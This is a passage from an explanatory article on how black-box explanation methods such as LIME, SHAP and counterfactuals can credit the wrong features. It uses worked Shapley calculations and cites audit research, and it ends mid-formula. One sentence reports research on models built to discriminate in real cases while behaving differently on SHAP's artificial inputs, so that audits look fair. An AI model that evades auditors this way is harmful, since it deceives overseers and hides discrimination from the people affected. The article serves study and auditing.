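# The limits of black-box explanations: how model decisions get attributed to the wrong features

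## What a black-box explanation is and what would make it correct

A black-box explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, based only on inputs sent to the model and the outputs it returned. The model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. A bank's model, for instance, takes facts about an applicant and returns a risk score. Each piece of the input, such as an income or a pixel in an image, is a feature. Many models combine features in ways too intricate for a person to follow, and companies keep the workings of many models private, so researchers have developed methods that explain decisions from the outside. An applicant may want an explanation to contest a refusal, and an auditor may want one to look for discrimination. Both need it to be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds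 plausible.

A hypothetical lender's model scores applicants on two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has missed a payment, and whether the applicant lives in a certain district. In the lender's past data, everyone who missed a payment lives in the district, and nobody else does. The score depends only on the missed payment. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same structure in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, with a function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ whose two binary inputs are always equal.

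An analyst who has only the past applications and their scores cannot tell which feature matters, because the records contain only applicants with both flags or neither, and four rules fit them equally well.

| Rule the model might follow | Neither flag | Both flags | Missed payment only | District only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment alone raises the risk score | low | high | high | low |
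| District alone raises it | low | high | low | high |
| Only the two together raise it | low | high | low | low |
| Either one raises it | low | high | high | high |

More past data would not help, because every new record falls into one of the first two columns. Instead, the analyst takes an application with both flags, changes the district, leaves the missed payment as it was and submits the result. The score stays high. An application with neither flag scores low and differs from the invented one only in the missed payment, so the missed payment must matter. If the model uses just one of the two features, the analyst now knows it is the missed payment. If it might use both, a second query, with the district flag alone, excludes the last rival rule.

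Two queries complete the table for two features, but twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and real models often take far more than twenty. Explanation methods therefore query the model on a sample of altered inputs and summarise its outputs. Much depends on how they choose the sample and what the summary means.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for an auditor's access to a system. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system: the auditor can see its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (the rates at which the output responds to small changes), and can train it further. Grey-box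 access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and used the system, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in grey-box access, while outside-the-box access is separate. For example, an auditor could have a company's training data but no way to query its model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) divide access to the model more finely, starting with its final output, then the raw score behind it, then its internal layers one at a time, working back from the output. Companies resist giving deeper access, citing trade secrecy and privacy. According to *Frontier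 AI Auditing*, outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced AI systems, and only at the developer's discretion.

At the lender, black-box access means submitting invented applications. White-box access would let the auditor read the model's formula and see that the district is not in it. Outside-the-box access would reveal that the two features always agreed in the training data, which the auditor could not learn from the formula or the queries.

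### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work

All three methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a decision after the model has been trained, using a procedure separate from the model. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to one output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case.

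1. Represent the document as a list of words, each present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random selections of words.
3. Submit every copy to the model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original document.
5. Choose a small number of words, and fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence of those words, with the nearer copies counting for more.

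The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ sets what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of images.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost always under "Atheism". They also note that a linear formula may fit badly if the model curves sharply even close to the case, and that the chosen pieces may be unable to express what the model does.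 For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no selection of patches will convey that. The explanation is also only local, so it may give little weight to a feature that matters greatly across the whole model, or the reverse.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and a base value, its average output when none of the case's features are known. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how far each moves the expected output. The size of the move can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages each feature's moves over all possible orders:

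$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any set of features that excludes feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in expected output from revealing feature $i$ after those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

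Suppose a different model outputs 1 (refuse) if an applicant has both a recent default and heavy debts, and 0 otherwise. Each occurs in half of all applicants, independently, so the base value is 1/4. For an applicant with both, revealing the default first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. Revealing it second raises the output from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. The default's attribution is the average of these gains, 3/8, and the attribution for heavy debts is the same. The base value and the two attributions add up to 1, the model's actual output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split an output into a sum of this kind, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the parts add up to the output, missing features have zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows.

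That proof doesn't settle what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so SHAP has to fill the gap with values from a baseline. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as drawing these values only from past cases that match the known features. That calculation is hard, so in practice they often draw from all past cases, which assumes that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this shortcut is the right definition, because explaining what the model does with its inputs requires the effect of *setting* a feature's value while leaving the rest alone. Drawing from all cases corresponds to setting the value, whereas drawing from matching cases corresponds to *observing* it, which also gives information about every feature that tends to accompany it. However, the shortcut feeds the model combinations that may never occur, such as an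 applicant with a missed payment who lives outside the lender's district.

A third option fills every gap from one fixed reference case. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They also conclude that filling from matching cases and filling from all cases agree in general only if the features are independent. In the lender example, these two approaches attribute different amounts of the decision to the district. An auditor who can only query the model must also get the past cases from another source.

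Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the third kind of explanation for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000, whom the lender refused and would have accepted at £45,000. In general form, the statement gives the values that led to a score and a set of different values that, with everything else constant, would have led to another. A good counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find one, they search for an input $x'$ that minimises

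$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the real case $x$. The search repeats with a larger and larger $\lambda$, which forces the output ever closer to the target. For $d$ they suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread, a measure that tends to produce changes to only a few features.

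The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the nearest change that would bring a below-average student up to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the distance was not adjusted for the spread of each feature, the nearest change that kept race to its two permitted values was a grade average of 8.4, far off the scale, and an exam score of 20.6. With the adjustment, the answer for the same student and model was 2.9 and 34.1. The search also uses gradients, which a company has for its own model but an outside auditor usually lacks. An auditor who can only query the model has to search by trial. The person who receives the explanation needs no access to the model.

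### Three causal questions

Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box techniques for counterfactual explanation mislead people because they do not reliably identify causal relationships between a system's input features and its outputs. They cite a systematic review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that existing black-box counterfactual algorithms are not grounded in causal theory and that the major ones produce spurious correlations. This criticism means different things depending on which of three causal questions an auditor wants the explanation to answer.

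**Does changing this input change the output?** This question is about the model, not the world it describes. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the model. The entered values cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Changing the district on the lender's form is an intervention on the model, and it differs from moving house. Anyone with black-box access can make this change as often as the developer permits, without a theory of why people miss payments. At the lender, changing the missed payment changes the output, but changing the district does not.

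**Is the feature connected to the outcome in the world?** The district is connected to whether borrowers repay, at least as a predictor. In the lender's data it predicts repayment exactly as well as a missed payment does, because the two always agree. A causal connection is stronger, since it means that changing the feature changes the outcome. A feature's effect on the score doesn't guarantee this. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a condition that produces a symptom. Treating the symptom may lower the risk that a model predicts while leaving the condition untouched. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the same distinction within SHAP. It reserves the word "causal" for attributions that account for how features influence one another in reality, as opposed to those that explain only the prediction algorithm.

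Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed with two experiments that a method suited to one of these questions can do worse on the other. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster under the version of SHAP that fills gaps from all cases than under the version that fills them from matching cases. This was almost inevitable, because for this type of model the first version's scores equal the changes that the test measures. The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and compared how many of the 40 each ranking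 recovered. Filling from matching cases did better, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had not used. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether someone wants to understand the model, as a refused loan applicant does, or the underlying biology, as a biologist does.

**Did a protected attribute lead to worse treatment?** A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that certain decisions may not legally depend on. One common measure is the difference between two groups in the model's average prediction, which Goyal and colleagues call the demographic parity gap. Suppose most residents of the lender's district belong to one ethnic group. That group then has a higher average risk score, and the gap is the same size whether the model uses the district or the missed payment, because the two rules give identical scores on real applicants.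 Measuring the gap therefore doesn't identify which input produced it, and showing that the district has no effect on the score doesn't rule out a gap.

Wachter and colleagues point out that an effect of the protected attribute on the output is evidence of possible discrimination but does not prove illegal discrimination, because the law may accept a justification. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, since it covers only some of the ways the decision could have gone differently. In their law-school model, the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race and those for white students did not, although the same model had scored them all. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

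### Three senses of "irrelevant"

Critics usually fault an explanation for crediting an irrelevant feature. Judging whether they are right requires a standard of correctness, and the field has not agreed on one. Haufe and colleagues observe that the inventors of LIME never defined which features it should highlight, so the only definition of importance is the algorithm itself. "Irrelevant" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a feature can be irrelevant in one sense and important in another.

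In the strictest sense, a feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. Chen and colleagues cite the Dummy axiom, which requires an attribution of zero for any such feature. The lender's district is irrelevant in this sense. This can be easy to verify from the model's formula. Someone who can only query the model can refute it with a single application whose output changes when the feature is altered, but confirming it requires testing every combination of the other inputs or making an assumption about the untested ones.

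A feature may also be irrelevant to one decision even though the model uses it for others. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines this irrelevance using minimal sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the present output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is irrelevant to the decision. The paper gives the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs 0 when all four are 0. In that case, features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 1 is irrelevant. The model still uses feature 1 in other cases. When features 2 and 3 are 0 and feature 4 is 1, switching feature 1 flips the output.

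This definition can give a different result from the simple test of changing one input. For example, a lender might approve anyone who has a good income or a guarantor with a good income. If the applicant has a good income and the guarantor doesn't, the guarantor's income is irrelevant by both standards. If both have good incomes, changing either one alone leaves the approval in place, so neither is relevant under the simple test. Both are relevant under the definition, because each is sufficient by itself.

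Finally, a model may make good use of a feature that has no relation to the real outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. Age alone doesn't predict the disease, but the model predicts worse without it. In their simplest formal version, a measurement $X_1$ equals the outcome $Y$ minus an unrelated disturbance $X_2$, so the best model adds the two inputs to recover $Y$. If $Y$ is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the measurement is −2 and the model returns 1. Changing only the disturbance input to 4 raises the output to 2, so the input affects the output. But if the disturbance had really been 4, the measurement would have been −3 and the output would still have been 1.

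Whether an explanation is wrong to credit age therefore depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If it is meant to describe age's effect on the model's output, the credit is correct. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively adopts a different standard, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard, crediting age is a mistake.

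The same ambiguity arises in bias audits. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model may give weight to sex because sex is related to job performance in its data, or because doing so removes an irrelevant difference between men and women from another measurement, such as a test score. An auditor cannot tell which from the weight alone and needs to know, from outside the model, how the features and the outcome relate in the data.

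## Worked calculations: how irrelevant features receive credit

An attribution can credit an irrelevant feature even when the software computes it correctly. The three models below, one for each sense of "irrelevant", are small enough to work out exact Shapley values by hand. The values have no sampling error, so any fault comes from how the score defines importance or how a reader interprets the score.

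### A feature that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which has the same structure as the lender example. Both inputs are 1 in half of all cases and both are 0 in the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two features' scores must add up to 1/2. The split depends on how the expected output is calculated when only some features are known. Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown features from past cases that match the known ones, while marginal Shapley values fill them in from all past cases.

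| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one entry. In every past case where $x_2$ is 1, $x_1$ is 1 as well, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal calculation holds $x_2$ at 1 but draws $x_1$ from everyone, and half of those values are 0. Each Shapley value averages a feature's gain when it comes first and its gain when it comes second:

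$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac14$$

$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\right]=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+(1-1)\right]=0$$

The conditional version gives the ignored feature as much credit as the feature that determines the output. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the Dummy axiom, which Shapley values are supposed to satisfy, because the axiom applies to the column of expected outputs and not to the model itself. Learning $x_2$ changes the expected output in the conditional column, so $x_2$ isn't a dummy there.

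A feature the model doesn't use can receive credit even if it is only partly correlated with one the model does use. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) considers a linear model $\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If $\beta_1 = 0$, the model doesn't use $X_1$, yet the conditional score of $X_1$ is $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$. When the correlation is 0.5 and the two features have equal values, $X_1$ receives a quarter of the credit.

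#### Observing a value and setting it

Observing that $x_2$ is 1 tells an analyst that $x_1$ is 1 too, and $x_1$ determines the output. Setting $x_2$ to 1 on the form breaks the link between the two inputs and leaves $x_1$ free to take either value. If $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$, the two versions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

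The marginal version samples the missing features jointly, so they keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the features in $S$. Janzing and colleagues show that the result equals the expected output when an intervention sets the features in $S$.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. With two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal orders. An attribution that respected the causal order would give the whole 1/2 to $x_1$ if $x_1$ caused $x_2$, and to $x_2$ if $x_2$ caused $x_1$. Averaging the two yields 1/4 each, and Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats a correlation as causation in both directions. The identity is correct, but the conclusion follows only if we interpret the scores causally. Equal credit is accurate as a measure of how well each input predicts the output,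 because either input alone predicts it perfectly.

#### What each version costs

Conditional scores depend only on the model's outputs for cases that occur. The four rules that fitted the lender's records agree on every real applicant, so all four have conditional scores of 1/4 for each feature. Marginal scores differ between some of the rules. A rule that uses one feature has a score of 1/2 for that feature and 0 for the other, while the two rules that use both features have a score of 1/4 for each. These differences come entirely from the rules' outputs for applicants with only one flag, who do not exist.

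A trained model has learned little about unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed while drawing the third from elsewhere nearly always creates an input in which the third no longer equals that product. The explanation still depends on the model's output for that input. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

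Conditional scores avoid these inputs but need much more knowledge of the data. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets of known features, each with its own distribution for the rest. The scores also change when someone adds a redundant column. In the previous section's model, which refuses applicants who have both a recent default and heavy debts, each feature scored 3/8. If someone adds a copy of the debts column under another name and the decisions stay the same, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for this situation raises the default's score to 5/12 and gives the two debt columns 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. They point out that if one column were a sensitive trait and the other a perfectly correlated stand-in, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers.

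Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a "catch-22" and defend neither side. Rozenfeld lists Janzing and colleagues among the supporters of marginal values, and Aas, Jullum and Løland among the supporters of conditional ones. One argument for conditional values is that giving credit to unused features can expose discrimination by proxy. Kumar and colleagues connect this argument with Adler and colleagues (2018), who hold that a feature's information can influence a model through other features that predict it, as in redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood in place of race. If $x_2$ were race, the conditional score of 1/4 would correctly show that the decisions are correlated with race, but not that the model reads the race column. The marginal score of 0 would correctly show that the model ignores that column, but it would not rule out the use of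 a proxy.

Sarpong and Commey treat such disagreements as differences in the question being asked. They score the features of $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), replacing left-out features with their values from a single reference case. With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature scores 1/2. With (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs between the two points. Both results are correct for their reference case, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which one they used along with the scores.

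A reader can't tell from the label "SHAP" which version produced a chart. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, computes something close to marginal values. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, offers both a marginal calculation and one that estimates conditional averages from the trees. Kumar and colleagues point out that even the conditional calculation gives no credit to a feature that appears in none of the trees. It therefore would not reveal that a feature in the model is a proxy for a column the model never uses.

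### A feature that no minimal sufficient set contains

If all features are independent, conditional and marginal values are equal, so that dispute disappears. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can mislead even then. One of their examples has four yes-or-no features, with all sixteen combinations equally likely.

When $x_3$ is 0, the output is 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. When $x_3$ is 1, the output equals $x_1$ if $x_4$ is 0 and $x_2$ if $x_4$ is 1.

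| | $x_1x_2 = 00$ | $x_1x_2 = 01$ | $x_1x_2 = 10$ | $x_1x_2 = 11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3x_4 = 00$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3x_4 = 01$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3x_4 = 10$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3x_4 = 11$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We want to explain the output at (0, 0, 1, 1), which is 0. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0 guarantees that output, since the whole first column is 0. Fixing $x_2$ at 0 and $x_4$ at 1 also guarantees it. Both features in each pair are needed, and every other sufficient set contains one of these pairs. The minimal sufficient sets, also called abductive explanations in this literature, are therefore {1, 2} and {2, 4}. By the definition in the previous section, features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant to this decision, and feature 3 is irrelevant because it is in neither set.

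The Shapley value of feature 3 is a weighted average of eight comparisons, one for each set of other features that an analyst might already know. The weights come from the Shapley formula.

| Already known | Weight | Expected output before | Expected output after revealing $x_3 = 1$ | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| $x_1$ | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/96 |
| $x_2$ | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/96 |
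| $x_4$ | 1/12 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/96 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_4$ | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/48 |
| $x_2, x_4$ | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes add up to 1/12, or about 0.083. For feature 4, the same procedure gives gains and losses that cancel.

| Already known | Weight | Expected output before | Expected output after revealing $x_4 = 1$ | Weighted change |
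|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/96 |
| $x_2$ | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 | −1/96 |
| $x_3$ | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/48 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/12 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/48 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 4 scores exactly 0, although it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Features 1 and 2 score −1/8 and −1/3. The four scores add up to the output minus the average, as they should: 0 − 3/8 = −3/8.

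Huang and Marques-Silva give another function in which the irrelevant feature gets the largest score in absolute value. The function returns 1 when exactly two of the first three features are 1 and the fourth is also 1. When all four features are 1, the output is 0, and the first three features guarantee this by themselves. Each of those three scores about −0.12, while the irrelevant fourth feature scores 0.17.

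#### Is this only one definition of relevance?

One objection is that the calculation is correct and Huang and Marques-Silva are judging the score by a standard no one claimed it would meet. This objection is reasonable for feature 3, because the model does use that feature in other cases. For example, it returns 1 for (1, 0, 1, 0) and 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0). Learning that $x_3$ is 1 raises the expected output from 3/8 to 1/2, because the rule for $x_3 = 1$ is easier to satisfy, and a positive score correctly reflects that increase.

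In reply, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a feature is relevant in their sense if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to reverse the decision. In the four-feature case, changing feature 2 alone or features 1 and 4 together can reverse the output, and no minimal change involves feature 3. This isn't independent evidence for their definition, because the features that appear in minimal sufficient sets are always the same ones that appear in minimal changes. But it does connect the definition to how people can get a decision reversed, since an applicant who wants a refusal overturned gains nothing from working on feature 3.

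The objection doesn't justify feature 4's score of 0. A reader might conclude from the score that the feature doesn't matter, which is false both for the model and for this case. When $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, and $x_3 = 1$, switching feature 4 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. The feature is also part of one of the two minimal changes that reverse the decision being explained. Its score is 0 because it raises the expected output when feature 1 is known and lowers it by the same amount when feature 2 is known.

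Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use an even smaller example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, with two yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. Otherwise it returns −1/2 if $x_2$ is 0 and 3/2 if $x_2$ is 1. In the case (1, 1), feature 1 guarantees the output and feature 2 has no influence on it. The average output is 3/4. Knowing only $x_1$ makes the expected output 1, and knowing only $x_2$ makes it 5/4. Feature 1 therefore gains 1/4 when it comes first and loses 1/4 when it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. Feature 2 receives the entire 1/4 difference between the output and the average. They also describe continuous models with the same fault, so it doesn't depend on yes-or-no inputs.

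These examples don't show how often trained models behave this way. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found examples by computing exact values for small functions. Their later refutation proves that examples exist for larger numbers of features and gives minimum counts. For four features, the proof guarantees that at least two of the 65,536 possible functions credit an irrelevant feature while giving a relevant one zero. The bounds are loose, so the real number may be much higher, but functions constructed for a proof are weak evidence about models fitted to data.

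#### Corrected scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the problem is the quantity SHAP puts into the Shapley formula, not the formula itself. They replace the expected output with a value of 1 if fixing a set of features at their current values guarantees the current output, and 0 if it doesn't. A feature then earns credit in an ordering only if adding it to the features before it makes the set sufficient to guarantee that output. Adding an irrelevant feature never does this, so it receives no credit.

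In the four-feature case, a set has value 1 if it contains feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4, and value 0 otherwise. Feature 3 never changes the value, so only the six orderings of the other three features matter. Adding feature 2 raises the value from 0 to 1 in four of these orderings, and adding feature 1 or feature 4 does so in one each. Feature 2 therefore scores 2/3, and features 1 and 4 score 1/6 each.

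In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) object that an all-or-nothing test ignores sets of features that only partly secure the decision. Their alternative, AxFi, also credits a set for blocking some of the minimal changes that would reverse the decision. For example, fixing feature 1 alone doesn't guarantee the output of 0, but it blocks the joint change to features 1 and 4. The last column below shows the unweighted version of their Shapley-based score.

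| Feature | In a minimal sufficient set? | Ordinary Shapley value | Corrected score | AxFi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Yes | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | No | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Both replacements give feature 3 a score of zero and feature 4 a nonzero score. Their scores otherwise differ, so this definition of relevance determines which features score zero but not how much credit the others should receive. The replacements also drop the minus signs, so their scores don't show whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

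The larger difficulty for a black-box auditor is checking that a set of features is sufficient, because the guarantee covers every possible combination of the other features' values. Létoffé and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly. Their software, nuSHAP, approximates the Shapley average, and for complex models it tests sufficiency only on a sample, which may be the training data. This test fails on the training data for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Every record with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$, and therefore an output of 1, so $x_2$ appears sufficient by itself, as does $x_1$. Each receives half of the credit, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

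Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, and was below 0.55 on nine of the eleven. They summarize this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The experiment shows that the choice of definition often changes the ranking on ordinary data, but it can't show which ranking is better, because it didn't check either one against an independent standard.

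### A feature that is unrelated to the outcome

A feature can matter to a model on every standard used so far and still have nothing to do with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. The doctor has asked the patient not to eat beforehand, and the patient has eaten breakfast anyway. The glucose reading follows a simplified formula:

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

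Diabetes is 1 for 15 per cent of patients and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are independent, so the probability that a patient has diabetes, given only what they ate, is always 15 per cent.

Suppose two patients both have a reading of 135. One ate 20 units of carbohydrate. Without diabetes, the formula predicts a reading of 93, so the noise would have to be 42, more than four standard deviations. With diabetes, it predicts 133, so the noise would have to be only 2. The reading is about 6,600 times as likely with diabetes as without it, and by Bayes' rule the probability of diabetes is 99.9 per cent. The other patient ate 100 units, for which the formula predicts 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. The reading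 is about 55 times as likely without diabetes as with it, and the probability of diabetes is 0.3 per cent.

A good model must therefore use breakfast. Given the glucose reading alone, the best estimate for both patients would be 37 per cent, much too low for one and much too high for the other. Breakfast is a suppressor, like age in the blood-pressure example. A large meal raises glucose, so a high reading after one is weaker evidence of diabetes.

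Shapley values reflect this use. If the model returns the exact probability, the conditional scores for the patient who ate 100 units follow from four probabilities: 0.15 with nothing known, 0.15 with breakfast known, 0.369 with glucose known and 0.003 with both known. Breakfast changes nothing when it comes first and lowers the probability by 0.366 when it comes second, so its score is the average, −0.183. The same calculation gives glucose 0.036. Across many patients, high carbohydrate intake goes with negative breakfast scores. This correctly describes the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, because the simulation contains no such effect.

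Switching to marginal values would not prevent the mistake. They measure how the model's output changes when the carbohydrate entry changes and the glucose entry stays fixed, and the output does fall when the carbohydrate entry rises.

Martin and Haufe's second simulation shows that the misreading can be worse when the feature does affect the disease. It adds body mass index (BMI) and average blood sugar to the glucose reading, and a high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes. BMI has a positive score on its own, but its contribution can turn negative alongside the blood measurements, for the same reason as breakfast's. The overall Shapley values then associate a high BMI with a lower risk, so a reader would get the direction of a real risk factor wrong.

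#### Why scoring features one at a time fails

An easy way to give breakfast no credit is to score each feature by how far it alone moves the expected outcome from its average. Breakfast alone leaves the risk at its average of 15 per cent, so it scores zero. Martin and Haufe report that several researchers have proposed remedies of this kind.

Some features carry information only in combination. Suppose an outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The probability of a 1 is 1/2, and seeing either coin alone doesn't change it, although the two coins together determine the outcome. A method that looks at features one at a time would therefore score both coins zero, and an auditor relying on it would conclude that neither matters, even in a model that uses both perfectly. (Martin and Haufe make this point with the product of two coin flips, which doesn't quite work, since a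 single head raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.)

#### The causal remedy and what it requires

Martin and Haufe's solution, causal-context Shapley or cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but changes how the other features enter the calculation. Ordinary conditional values observe them. The new method observes only the feature it is scoring and sets the others by intervention. For a feature $X_j$ and a set $S$ of other features, it uses

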